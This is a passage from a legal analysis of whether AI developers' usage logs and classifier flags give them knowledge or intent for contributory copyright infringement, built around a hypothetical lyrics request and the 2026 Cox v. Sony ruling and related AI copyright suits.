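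Applied to the developer, the ruling means that an unread flag is not actual knowledge, and neither, on its face, is an unread match, even if an employee could open the log entry in two seconds. One objection is that Sulyma was an individual receiving mail, while the developer is an organization that built its logs to learn what its users do. But the Court also considered organizations. The Secretary of Labor can sue pension managers too, and the government had warned that the Secretary would struggle to meet the deadline if the law treated the department as knowing everything in the many reports it receives each year. The Court mentioned this as one reason its reading of the statute made sense.

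*Sulyma* interpreted a deadline in a pension law, so copyright judges are not bound to follow it. In 2025, Hardin and Lindzen's *Brief for Joshua Moon and the United States Internet Preservation Society* urged the Supreme Court to adopt *Sulyma*'s definition of actual knowledge for contributory infringement. The Ninth Circuit already requires "actual knowledge" and, like *Sulyma*, contrasts it with "reason to know," so a developer could argue for that definition there without any new ruling.

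The ruling also lists ways to prove a person's awareness despite a denial: electronic records showing that the person viewed a document, evidence that he acted on what it contained, and willful blindness. Shnitser, in *Opinion analysis*, described the list as a roadmap for pension managers, who can collect data on how workers use online documents. An AI developer may hold similar data on its own staff, such as Anthropic's log of the conversations its reviewers open.

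Acting on a record is also evidence of knowing what it contains, but automation complicates this. Suppose the matching software finds "Paper Harbor" in the answer, sends the user a warning that names the song and adds a strike to the account, without any human involvement. An employee who did these things would plainly know of the infringement. Here, the managers know that the software sends such warnings, but none knows about this one. Under *Sulyma* the company would still lack actual knowledge, although a judge might find it hard to accept that it could formally accuse a customer of something it did not know about.

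### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company can know something only through people, so the law needs rules about whose awareness counts. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a company generally has notice of a fact that an employee knows if the fact is material to the employee's duties. The main exceptions are for employees who are acting against the company or who owe someone else a duty of secrecy. YouTube's founders ran the site and decided which clips to remove, so Cabranes treated their emails as evidence of what YouTube itself knew.

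Under the rule, the job of the person who reads a conversation matters. If a member of the copyright team sees the lyrics to "Paper Harbor," the developer knows about them. If a reviewer sees them while checking a conversation for signs of self-harm, the developer can argue that song lyrics had nothing to do with her duties. That argument is weaker if she is required to report any violation she comes across. Contractors can also be a company's agents, so a developer that hires an outside firm to read conversations may still be treated as knowing what the firm's reviewers see.

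Different employees may also hold different parts of the knowledge. A reviewer may know that the chatbot printed the song but not who owns it, while someone in the licensing department knows that the company has no license for it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a prosecution over unreported cash withdrawals, the federal appeals court in Boston allowed a jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims against the government, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this approach as a loose form of constructive knowledge. The second view fits the actual-knowledge standard better, because the first can find that a company had knowledge when none of its employees had it.

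The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, so the program is not an agent whose knowledge passes to the company. Judges have long applied this idea to simple software without difficulty. The result is odder when the classifier is a language model that reads each conversation and records in plain English that the user obtained the complete lyrics to "Paper Harbor." A company that replaces human reviewers with such a model would detect more infringement than before but have legal knowledge of less of it.

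A judge could avoid that result by treating the model's reports as the company's knowledge once they reach a place where employees are supposed to read them, such as a review queue. Judge Lee allowed something like this at the pleading stage, when she accepted the music publishers' allegation about Anthropic's guardrail notices. At trial, the developer could answer that a queue of 100,000 unread reports is no different from Sulyma's unread documents. That answer would be much weaker if the developer had set up the queue so that nobody would read it. A jury could compare that to Cox deleting BMG's notices before its staff could see them.

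### Knowing that the copy is unlawful

The employee who reads the conversation learns that the chatbot printed the song, but not necessarily that anyone infringed. The user could be the songwriter, someone working for a karaoke company with a license, or a critic preparing a line-by-line review that counts as fair use. Section 512(c) refers to knowledge that the material "is infringing," and under that wording, knowing that a copy exists is not enough.

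In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), record companies sued Vimeo, a video site, over amateur videos set to well-known songs, some of which its employees had watched. The Second Circuit held that a service does not have red flag knowledge merely because an employee saw a video that plays all or nearly all of a recognizable song. It reasoned that employees are not copyright experts and cannot be expected to tell infringement from parody. Even an expert could not know by watching whether the user had a license, and the service had no duty to find out. According to IP Update's *Provider's degree of control affects DMCA safe harbor*, the same court found neither actual nor red flag knowledge in the Shutterstock case, although a reviewer had looked at every one of the photographer's pictures.

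A chatbot conversation often contains more evidence of whether a use is infringing than a video does. Someone who asks for "the full lyrics of Paper Harbor for my lyrics site" has named the song and the purpose, and nothing in that request suggests a review or a parody. A reviewer who read only "print the words to Paper Harbor" would know much less. The developer also knows whether it has its own license from the publisher, which answers part of the question without investigating the user. If the possibility of a license or a fair use defense always prevented knowledge, no company would know of any infringement until a court had ruled on it. The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar argument about repeat infringers in *BMG*.

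What people at the company wrote is often the best evidence of what they believed. Karim called the clips "blatantly illegal," and the Second Circuit thought a jury could believe him. If the reviewer marks the "Paper Harbor" conversation as "song lyrics," she has only described the answer. If she marks it as "copyright violation" and the company suspends the user on that ground, the developer will struggle to claim later that it thought the copy might have been licensed. She could still be wrong about the law or the facts, but if she is, there was no infringement, and the developer cannot be liable for helping with one.

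A notice from the publisher is stronger evidence of infringement than the conversation because the publisher should know who owns the song and who has permission to use it, but it is still an accusation. Hardin and Lindzen, who represent the owner of an online forum in a long-running copyright suit, cite a 2023 California decision that describes a takedown notice as only a claim of infringement. They contrast it with their client's case, in which the federal appeals court in Denver decided that receiving a notice could satisfy the knowledge requirement.

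Hardin and Lindzen also cite a 2017 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues as proof that takedown notices are unreliable. The study estimated that 4.2 percent of notices targeted material that did not match the work in question and that 7.3 percent raised a possibility of lawful use. But if the two groups do not overlap, about 88 percent of notices had neither problem. A company that received a notice and had no particular reason to doubt it would be justified in believing it. The company could also check by asking the user to show a license.

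The publisher usually cannot see other people's conversations with the chatbot. It may find "Paper Harbor" on the user's website without knowing that a chatbot supplied the text, or it may get the lyrics only by prompting the chatbot itself. It will therefore often say in its notice only that the chatbot reproduces the song. The developer gets the missing details when it searches its logs and finds the conversation of 3 March. If it receives the notice and does not search, a New York court would probably find that it had reason to know. The outcome in the Ninth Circuit is less certain. Judge Patel's order that Napster search its index for listed works helps the publisher, but she was enforcing an injunction against a company that had probably already broken the law.

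### Predicting the next infringement

So far, this report has discussed what the developer knew about a past conversation. By the time the developer learns that the chatbot printed "Paper Harbor," it has already given all the help it could with that copy. A court that wants to hold the developer responsible will usually look at what it did next, so the court needs to know whether the developer learned anything from the record about future infringements.

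The Fourth Circuit's example of the leased video recorders in *BMG* assumes that it can, because customers known to infringe are substantially certain to do so again. The judges put no number on "substantially certain." A rule that statisticians owe to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how repetition adds up. If something has happened in each of *n* past weeks and nothing else is known, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the following week at

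(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For an account that has obtained protected lyrics in each of the last 20 weeks, the estimate is 21/22, or about 95 percent. After a single week it is 67 percent, which is surely too high, because the rule starts by assuming that every rate of infringement is equally likely, when in fact most users seldom or never infringe. A reviewer would also have other information. For example, a user who kept asking after a warning is more likely to go on than one who stopped for a month.

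The estimate depends on the accuracy of the 20 records behind it. The pattern is strong evidence if a person read and confirmed each record or it exactly matched a catalog entry. Unreviewed flags are weaker evidence, because the classifier may have made the same mistake 20 times.

Even a reliable pattern of infringement on one account does not show which song the user will ask for next. If the publisher of "Paper Harbor" owns a tenth of the songs this user asks for, the chance that next week's infringement involves one of its works is about 9.5 percent. Over 30 weeks, at the same rate, the chance of at least one rises to 95 percent. The example in *BMG* does not address this problem, which would matter little to an internet provider because it can only disconnect the customer, whatever he copies. An AI developer can also suspend an account, and for that remedy it needs to know the account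 but not which song the user will ask for next.

A pattern in requests for one song can show which work will be copied without showing who will ask for it. Suppose the developer finds that the chatbot printed "Paper Harbor" in 300 of the 400 conversations from March. The developer cannot say who will ask in April, but it can be practically certain that many people will and that the chatbot will usually print the song. If even one in twenty of those copies infringes, the chance that a month with 300 of them passes without an infringement is about one in five million. The developer could prevent the infringement by adding one title to a filter, without knowing any user's name.

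Whether a recurring pattern counts as knowledge of a particular infringement depends on which of the Ninth Circuit's phrases a judge applies. In *Perfect 10* the operator had to know that "specific infringing material" was available through its system, and a song that the chatbot prints on request comes close to that description. *Luvdarts* required knowledge of specific acts of infringement, and no one can identify an act that an unknown person has not yet committed. The *Perfect 10* version fits a chatbot better because it concerns the material, which the developer can block. But the judges who wrote it were thinking of photographs on web pages, which stayed in one place and already infringed before Google linked to them.

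## Is knowledge still enough after Cox v. Sony?

In 2018, the year the Fourth Circuit decided *BMG*, Sony Music Entertainment and other music copyright owners sued the same internet provider, Cox Communications. They had hired MarkMonitor, a firm that looked for their songs on file-sharing networks and traced each copy to an internet address. In 2013 and 2014, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox could match an address to a subscriber's account, but not to the person who had used the connection.

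Cox's rules, as the National Law Review describes them, were to warn a subscriber after a second notice, suspend service after further notices until the subscriber acknowledged the warning, and close the account after thirteen notices. Cox closed only 32 accounts for infringement in those two years. According to Ochoa, it closed hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement, found the infringement willful, and awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total.

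In 2024 the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and would have earned the same if every subscriber had stopped infringing. It upheld the contributory claim and ordered a new trial on damages. Cox argued on appeal that a notice of past infringement doesn't prove that the same subscriber will infringe again, but it had not raised this with the trial judge, so the finding of knowledge stood. The appeals court also thought the jury could find that Cox had kept known infringers connected to avoid losing revenue. The Supreme Court declined to review the vicarious ruling and took only Cox's appeal. It was therefore considering a provider that, on the jury's view of the evidence, knew which accounts were infringing, expected them to continue, and kept serving them.

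### The rule: inducement or a tailored service

On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement by taking specific steps to encourage it, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that customers could make no substantial or commercially important lawful use of it.

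Thomas took inducement from *Grokster*, in which two companies had marketed file-sharing software as a way to infringe and had pursued former Napster users. Tailoring restates the *Sony* test, since a service is tailored to infringement if it is not capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Thomas would not extend liability beyond these two forms because the Copyright Act has no rule on liability for other people's infringement, and Congress ordinarily writes such a rule when it wants one. He added that the two forms correspond to the two in the Patent Act, which Stevens had borrowed from in *Sony*.

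Knowledge alone does not prove intent under this rule. Thomas relied on Holmes's example of a liquor seller in the *Ben-Hur* case, and on a footnote in *Grokster* under which a court cannot find contributory infringement merely because a company failed to prevent infringement. He rejected the claim against Cox because Cox had not promoted infringement, had discouraged it with warnings, suspensions and terminations, and sold internet access, which its customers use for many lawful purposes.

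In his introduction, Thomas described a company that serves the public "with knowledge that it will be used by some to infringe copyrights." Such general awareness was already not enough in *BMG* and *Luvdarts*. Under the decision, knowing about a particular customer is not enough either. Cox knew which accounts MarkMonitor had reported, and the Court held that it was not liable for keeping them connected. Thomas also rejected the Fourth Circuit's view that a company contributes to infringement by supplying a product to someone it knows will use it to infringe.

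Ochoa and others have criticized the Court's reasoning. Laura Heymann, a copyright scholar, points out in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) that the opinion's discussion never mentions *Gershwin*, on which hundreds of lower courts had relied, or any lower court decision except the one under review. Ochoa notes that Thomas cited Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster* for the idea of tailoring, although she neither used the word nor suggested that her two grounds were the only ones. These are good objections, but lower courts must still follow the rule.

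Cox had also asked whether knowing of someone else's infringement is enough to make a company's own infringement willful, a finding that raises the maximum damages. The Court did not answer. Ochoa infers from the rest of the opinion that such knowledge is not enough.

### The argument from the safe harbor

Sony argued that the Court's rule would make part of the 1998 Act pointless. Section 512 protects providers with a real policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and Sony said Congress would have had no reason to offer that protection if a provider that never cut anyone off faced no liability.

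Thomas answered that the safe harbors only create defenses. A provider that fails to qualify for one can still argue that it did not infringe, and section 512(l) bars courts from counting the failure against that argument. This reading of the text is hard to fault, because a condition for a defense is not a duty, but it doesn't explain what Congress thought access providers needed protection from. Heymann adds that the opinion twice treats the termination policy as the only condition for protection, and that it cites the wrong section of the statute.

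Ochoa suggests a better answer than the one Thomas gave. Congress left access providers out of the notice-and-takedown system because they have nothing to take down, and Sony was trying to impose by lawsuit a duty that Congress had spared them. That answer would have distinguished Cox from services that store users' files, but Thomas's broader answer does not.

As Ochoa notes, the safe harbors are still useful after Cox because they also protect a hosting service against direct and vicarious claims, which require no intent, so a host still has good reason to remove material when a copyright owner complains. AI developers probably can't use the safe harbors for a chatbot's answers, so they gain more from Cox than a company like YouTube, which already had a statutory defense.

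### Justice Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's rule. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for older common-law rules that base liability on fault. One is aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for helping someone commit a wrong if he intends the other person to succeed. Like the Fourth Circuit in *BMG*, she accepted that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge that a result is substantially certain.

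Sotomayor thought Sony's evidence fell short because Cox knew which connections were used to infringe, but not who used them. In her example of a family home, Cox would know after three notices that someone was substantially certain to use that connection to infringe again, but not which member of the household, or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served university housing, hospitals, military bases and smaller internet providers with thousands of customers each. She would not infer that Cox meant to help an infringer it could not identify.

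An AI developer often knows more than that. A chatbot account usually has one user, and the logs contain that person's own words. If the user who asked for "Paper Harbor" explains that he is filling an unlicensed lyrics site, and keeps asking for songs after a warning, the developer has fairly direct evidence of who will infringe and why. Sotomayor would still have required proof that the developer meant to help him, and she observed that supplying an internet connection is as consistent with lawful purposes as with unlawful ones, which is also true of supplying a general chatbot. But the logs would remain important evidence under her approach, so her disagreement with the majority could change the outcome of a chatbot case, though it did not in Cox.

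She also warned that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" for copyright infringement, whatever they know and whether or not they act on it, and so have little reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions. The warning is most convincing for companies like Cox, which charge a flat fee and are therefore unlikely to be vicariously liable. It applies less well to AI developers, because copyright owners also accuse them of making the infringing copies themselves. A developer facing that claim has a reason to block protected lyrics regardless of what the Court held in Cox about liability for users' infringement.

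### What is left of the Napster test

The most natural reading of Cox is that the Napster test no longer establishes liability. The test combines specific knowledge with a failure to act, and Thomas held that neither proves intent, so the company won even though it had both. The law firm Cooley, in *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026), reads the decision as rejecting material contribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that the Court rejected every basis for contributory liability beyond inducement and tailoring. X Corp. (2026), which hosts users' posts and so resembles Napster more than Cox does, made the same argument to a federal judge in June.

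A trial judge in the Central District of California has applied Cox in this way to two large platforms. Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* describes one of the cases, in which a man named Lee sued eBay over karaoke machines that allegedly contained his songs. eBay apparently removed the listings he reported, but he also wanted it to keep new ones off the site, much as Judge Patel had ordered Napster to keep listed songs out of its index. In July 2026 the Central District judge rejected the claim because Lee had alleged only that eBay knowingly left listings up.

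On 5 August the judge dismissed Lee's claim against YouTube as well. Lee had alleged that YouTube could remove infringing videos, had the opportunity to do so, and knowingly left some up. These allegations very nearly match the Napster test, but they were not enough to save the claim. But Lee had no lawyer to argue for a narrower reading of Cox, and Goldman thinks the eBay claim would probably have failed under the old law too.

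Another judge in the same district had reached the opposite result six days after Cox. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer's company alleged that it had sent Twitter takedown notices for 111 photographs and that Twitter had done nothing. Judge Frimpong took these allegations as true and applied the Ninth Circuit's old rule. She held that the notices gave Twitter actual knowledge and that removing the pictures would have been a simple measure. In a footnote, she distinguished Cox because Twitter had received notice of specific infringing material and taken no action, and because Grecco had alleged that Twitter's infringement was willful.

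The footnote is weak. Goldman (2026) objects in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* that Cox had also received a great many notices, and he suspects that Frimpong had written most of her opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. The contributory claim should also have failed under *Cox* because she held that leaving the photographs up did not show an aim of promoting infringement, which rules out inducement, and Twitter plainly has substantial lawful uses.

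The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reads the ruling more sympathetically. On its account, Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter allegedly ignored concrete notices. Thomas did mention Cox's warnings and suspensions, but he used them to show that Cox had not encouraged its subscribers to infringe, and a company that does nothing has not encouraged anyone either. Frankfurt Kurnit also takes *Grecco* to mean, at least provisionally, that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement. This is doubtful too, because willful blindness is a substitute for knowledge and can't prove more than knowledge would.

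A better argument for *Grecco* is that hosting differs from providing access, and Goldman thinks the judge may have had this in mind. Twitter kept displaying the photographs identified in the notices, whereas Cox had no copies on its equipment. The Napster test was also about material on the operator's system. Thomas wrote of "the provider of a service" without excepting hosts, but as Heymann notes, he did not say whether his rule applies equally to other kinds of service provider. Ochoa expects the hard test to come when a host outside the safe harbor relies on *Cox*. In some cases, the defendant may also have done more than leave material up. According to PPC Land's *Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X*, a judge let a material contribution claim against Tesla proceed despite *Cox*. The plaintiff had alleged that the repost greatly widened the original post's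 audience.

Judge Frimpong also allowed a direct infringement claim, reasoning that Twitter's failure to act on the notices made it an active participant in displaying the photographs. If other judges agreed, a host that ignored notices could still be liable without any claim for contributory infringement. But Goldman thinks this conflicts with Ninth Circuit precedent, and in June 2026 a judge in northern California rejected a similar argument against YouTube in *Art Records v. YouTube*.

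One can also defend the result in *Napster* without defending its test. Napster's executives had promoted the service with screenshots showing infringing files, and Parker's document treated pirated music as the reason people used it. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court described former Napster users as a known source of demand for infringement. A court today could plausibly find from such evidence that Napster had induced infringement. It could not easily find that the service was tailored to infringement, because Beezer accepted that the system was capable of lawful uses. The record companies would still have their vicarious claim, which *Cox* did not affect.

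Napster would therefore probably lose again, but this time because of its intent and how it earned money. Its knowledge would matter only as evidence of that intent. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will now argue that specific knowledge implies intent, though he thinks that Cox, taken literally, requires some affirmative step to promote infringement.

The table shows how these approaches apply to the user who obtained "Paper Harbor," assuming that he infringed. The *Grecco* column is based on the assumption that other judges would extend Frimpong's reasoning from a host to a chatbot.

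| What the developer did | Napster test | Cox majority | Sotomayor's aiding and abetting | *Grecco* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew only that some users obtain protected lyrics | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Received a notice naming the song and the account, and did nothing | Liable | Not liable | Possibly liable, if it knew this user would almost certainly infringe again and meant to help him | Probably liable |
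| Received the same notice, warned the user and kept serving him | Possibly liable, if it could easily have done more | Not liable | Probably not liable | Unclear |
| Advertised the chatbot as a free source of hit lyrics, without knowing of any particular user | Not liable under this test | Liable for inducement | Liable for inducement | Liable for inducement |

### The claims against Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

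Copyright owners suing AI developers have mostly not tried to preserve the old rule. The music publishers withdrew their contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic in April 2026, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* records that they then filed a new complaint without those claims. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the publishers cannot bring them again. Cox explains why they gave up the contributory claim, but not why they gave up the vicarious one, which Judge Lee had allowed and the Supreme Court had left alone. Dropping the vicarious claim removed a tension in their case, since their main argument is that Anthropic itself, rather than its users, copied the lyrics.

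In June 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Stein for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the parties' written claims and answers. It argued that The New York Times could not meet the intent standard in Cox. The Times did not defend its claim. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, the newspaper proposed a new complaint with no contributory claim against OpenAI and a different one against Microsoft. The new claim alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI, had designed it specifically to train OpenAI's models, and had selected material for it that disproportionately featured the Times's work. The Times was trying to fit the Court's category of a tailored service. It also now alleged that the direct infringer was OpenAI rather than ChatGPT's users.

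In August Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the *Daily News* add the new theory, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* reproduces the order. He dismissed with prejudice the material contribution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft based on users' infringement. The Center for Investigative Reporting had already filed a complaint without its contributory claim. He also dismissed with prejudice the active claim of Ziff Davis, a digital publisher. Its claims about newer models, including o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, had been on hold, and he dismissed those without prejudice, so Ziff Davis may bring them again.

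These outcomes are good evidence of how well-funded plaintiffs judge their chances after Cox, but weaker evidence of what the law is. Judge Stein denied OpenAI's motion as moot because the plaintiffs had already agreed to what it asked for, so he did not have to decide whether Cox defeats a claim against a developer that ignored notice of a particular article. The plaintiffs also gave up little, because they kept their direct infringement claims. The law firm Morrison Foerster had suggested in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* that Cox might shift attention to direct liability, as it has in these suits.

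Contributory claims against AI companies can still survive if they concern intent. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts (small automated programs) for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that they said contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA replied that the scripts were part of a general toolkit for building language models, with many lawful uses. In May 2026 the judge, ruling only on the allegations, looked at the scripts rather than the toolkit and found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use, as Frankfurt Kurnit explains.

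If other courts follow him, a developer could not rely on a chatbot's general usefulness to protect a separate feature built to supply infringing copies. Film studios are arguing that Cox does not bar their claim that the image generator Midjourney intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

### Appeals and bills in Congress

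*Grecco*, *Lee* and *Nazemian* are trial court rulings, which do not bind other judges. The appeal that the Supreme Court sent back because of *Cox* may not settle much either. In that case, a jury in 2022 ordered Grande Communications, an internet provider, to pay record companies nearly $46.8 million. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, upheld Grande's liability but ordered a new trial on damages. On 6 April 2026, in *Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it.

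The record companies no longer want to argue the merits. In *Appellees/Cross-Appellants' Supplemental Letter Brief*, their lawyer, Amstutz (2026), told the court on 29 July that Cox had eliminated material contribution as a standalone theory for internet service providers. She quoted the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, calling the decision "cataclysmic." The companies had offered to drop the case for good, but Grande refused because it hoped to recover about $4 million that it said it had spent on a bond during the appeal. The concession is significant because the change in law hurt the companies that made it. But a sharp break in the law also supports their request that each side pay its own costs, and the concession covers only internet service providers, not hosts or AI developers.

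Congress could restore liability based on knowledge, since the Court was interpreting a statute. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could define material contribution, specify the knowledge or intent it requires, or make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory. According to the ABA Journal, the record companies' trade body asked policymakers to look at the ruling's impact. Ochoa doubts that Congress could agree on a bill that would satisfy the main interest groups. On 30 June, a House subcommittee held a hearing on updating copyright law. Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) reports bipartisan concern about online piracy and unauthorized digital replicas of people.

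The bills that followed in September deal mainly with foreign piracy. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) announced the DEFEND IP Act on 24 September, less than two weeks after Representative Darrell Issa proposed the American Copyright Protection Act. Van der Sar explains in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* that both would let copyright owners obtain court orders requiring internet providers, and large services that look up website addresses, to block foreign pirate sites. Issa's bill would also cover virtual private networks, which people can use to get around the blocks. Such an order could cut off a foreign lyrics site that posted "Paper Harbor," but it would not make the developer of the chatbot that printed the song liable for the copy.

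## What can logs still prove in a US copyright case?

Since *Cox*, a copyright owner who sues an AI developer for contributing to its users' infringement has to prove that the developer intended that infringement. Usage logs can help prove intent, and they can show whether a particular feature has any lawful use. They are also relevant to two claims that *Cox* did not change, vicarious infringement and direct infringement by the developer. Every claim except direct infringement also requires proof that a user infringed, and logs are often the best evidence of that.

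### Grokster and the evidence of intent

In the leading case on intent, *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies competing for Napster's users, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that let people's computers exchange files directly, with no central server. Neither company had an index like Napster's, so neither knew which files its users copied or when, but both knew that people mainly used the software to infringe. The studios and record companies that sued them had notified them of 8 million copyrighted files available through the software, and a statistician found that nearly 90 percent of the files on one network were copyrighted. The Ninth Circuit still ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, reasoning that the software had substantial lawful uses and that the two companies had not known of specific infringements when they could have acted.

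The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Justice Souter's opinion held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object by clear statements or other active steps. A company can have that object without knowing which songs people will copy.

Souter stressed three kinds of evidence. The companies had pursued Napster's former users, a known source of demand for infringement. They had made no attempt to develop a filter. They also sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. But he wrote that the advertising income alone would not have justified an inference of intent, and the footnote that the Court later relied on in *Cox* made the same point about the missing filter, at least where the product has substantial lawful uses.

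StreamCast's executives also monitored how many songs by certain commercial artists were available on their network, and they wanted it to have more copyrighted songs than rival networks. This is the closest thing in *Grokster* to a modern usage log. The count alone would have shown only general awareness, but it became evidence of intent because the executives wanted the number to rise.

The developer whose chatbot printed "Paper Harbor" could respond to its count of 400 requests by adding the song to a filter, offering the publisher a license, or telling advertisers that the chatbot is replacing lyrics sites. The count is the same in all three cases, but only the pitch to advertisers resembles what StreamCast did.

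Souter did not require the company to have sent its message to anyone. StreamCast had drafted advertisements aimed at Napster's users, and he treated them as evidence of its purpose, although the record did not establish that it had released them. An internal message about what the logs contain could also be evidence of purpose. Souter also counted as evidence the companies' replies to customers who had emailed for help playing copyrighted films, although Grokster's founder said he often had not read those emails fully.

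Those replies are an awkward precedent for chatbots, which answer such requests automatically and in huge numbers. A copyright owner could argue that a chatbot's helpful answer is the developer's own response to the customer. The developer could reply that nobody at the company chose to give it, and that Souter excluded ordinary technical support from the conduct that proves inducement. The owner's argument would be much stronger if employees had read a sample of these answers and decided not to change them.

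### Removing a block that worked

A developer that reads its logs and then changes its product leaves better evidence of intent than one that only reads them. Warner Bros. Discovery makes this kind of allegation in *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), its complaint against an image and video generator. Midjourney added video in June 2025, letting subscribers "animate" images they had already generated. According to Warner, the service at first refused to animate many images of Warner's characters. In August Midjourney announced an improvement to its video moderation and told subscribers to expect "fewer blocked jobs." Warner says this announcement marked the removal of these blocks, and it sued three weeks later.

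If that is right, Midjourney's conduct differs from Grokster's. Grokster never had a filter, while Midjourney had one, knew that it stopped at least some copies of Warner's characters, and removed it. Midjourney also presented the change to paying customers as a benefit.

But a company can have good reasons to loosen a filter. Filters refuse lawful requests too, and if unlawful requests are rare, most refusals may be mistakes. Suppose Midjourney's filter had been refusing 100,000 videos a day. Removing it would have mainly helped people making lawful videos if 9,000 of those refused showed protected characters, but would have mainly restored infringement if 90,000 did. A log of refused jobs could show the actual share, to within about five percentage points, from a random sample of 400. If Midjourney's staff had looked at such a sample before making the change, their findings would be some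 of the most useful evidence in the case.

Even the worse figure would not decide the legal question. Removing a filter leaves a company without one, and under Souter's footnote, lacking a filter is not enough for liability. Midjourney can therefore call the removal a failure to prevent infringement, but Warner has the better argument that it was an active step, because someone had to decide to do it. Still, the step must have been meant to promote infringement. An email saying that subscribers were canceling because they couldn't animate Batman would be strong evidence of that purpose, while one saying that the filter used too much computing power would not, even though the harm to Warner would be the same.

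Warner's other allegations are closer to the Kalem Company's advertisements for *Ben-Hur*. It says that Midjourney uses its characters in marketing and displays subscribers' images and videos on a public "Explore" page and a continuous video channel to attract more subscribers. Midjourney's records could help either side. Showing a Superman video on the channel looks like promotion if employees picked it, but is weaker evidence of what anyone at the company wanted if software chose it from thousands of popular clips.

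In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claims based on the pleadings alone. It argued that nothing showed it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026)). The studios answered that their complaints were full of allegations of intent and that the motion did not address vicarious infringement (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). Midjourney replied on 25 August that the studios had pieced together bare assertions and other people's conduct, none of which amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*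 (2026).

OpenAI had filed the same kind of motion, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* points out, and the news publishers dropped their claims rather than contest it. The film studios have a stronger claim because Warner alleges that Midjourney made a deliberate choice about its product, while the news publishers alleged mainly that OpenAI ignored what it knew or should have known. Judge John Kronstadt must take Warner's allegation as true in deciding the motion, so Midjourney's logs will matter only if the claim survives.

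### The intent of particular people

A company can only intend something through the people who run it, and the music publishers have tried suing those people directly. In a second lawsuit against Anthropic, they moved their contributory claim from the company to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another co-founder, Benjamin Mann. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* attributes the switch to *Cox* and suggests that the publishers wanted to focus on what the two men intended. In the new allegations, the publishers use the men's testimony in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an earlier suit by authors, and other evidence about Anthropic's downloading of pirated works. No court had ruled on these allegations when the publishers made them.

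That evidence concerns how Anthropic collected its training material, so usage logs have little to do with it. A similar claim based on users' conduct would be harder to prove. Executives rarely read individual conversations and are more likely to see a summary or a chart, which would give them general awareness. A publisher would need to connect a named executive to a decision about infringement, for instance through a report he received and the instruction he sent back. The log of who opened a conversation might instead identify a reviewer with no say over the product.

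### One feature or the whole product

The other way to prove intent after *Cox* is to show that the service is tailored to infringement. A copyright owner would almost certainly lose that argument about a general chatbot as a whole, because it has so many lawful uses. But *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, the authors' suit over scripts for downloading a dataset called The Pile, suggests that the owner may be able to make the argument about one part of the product.

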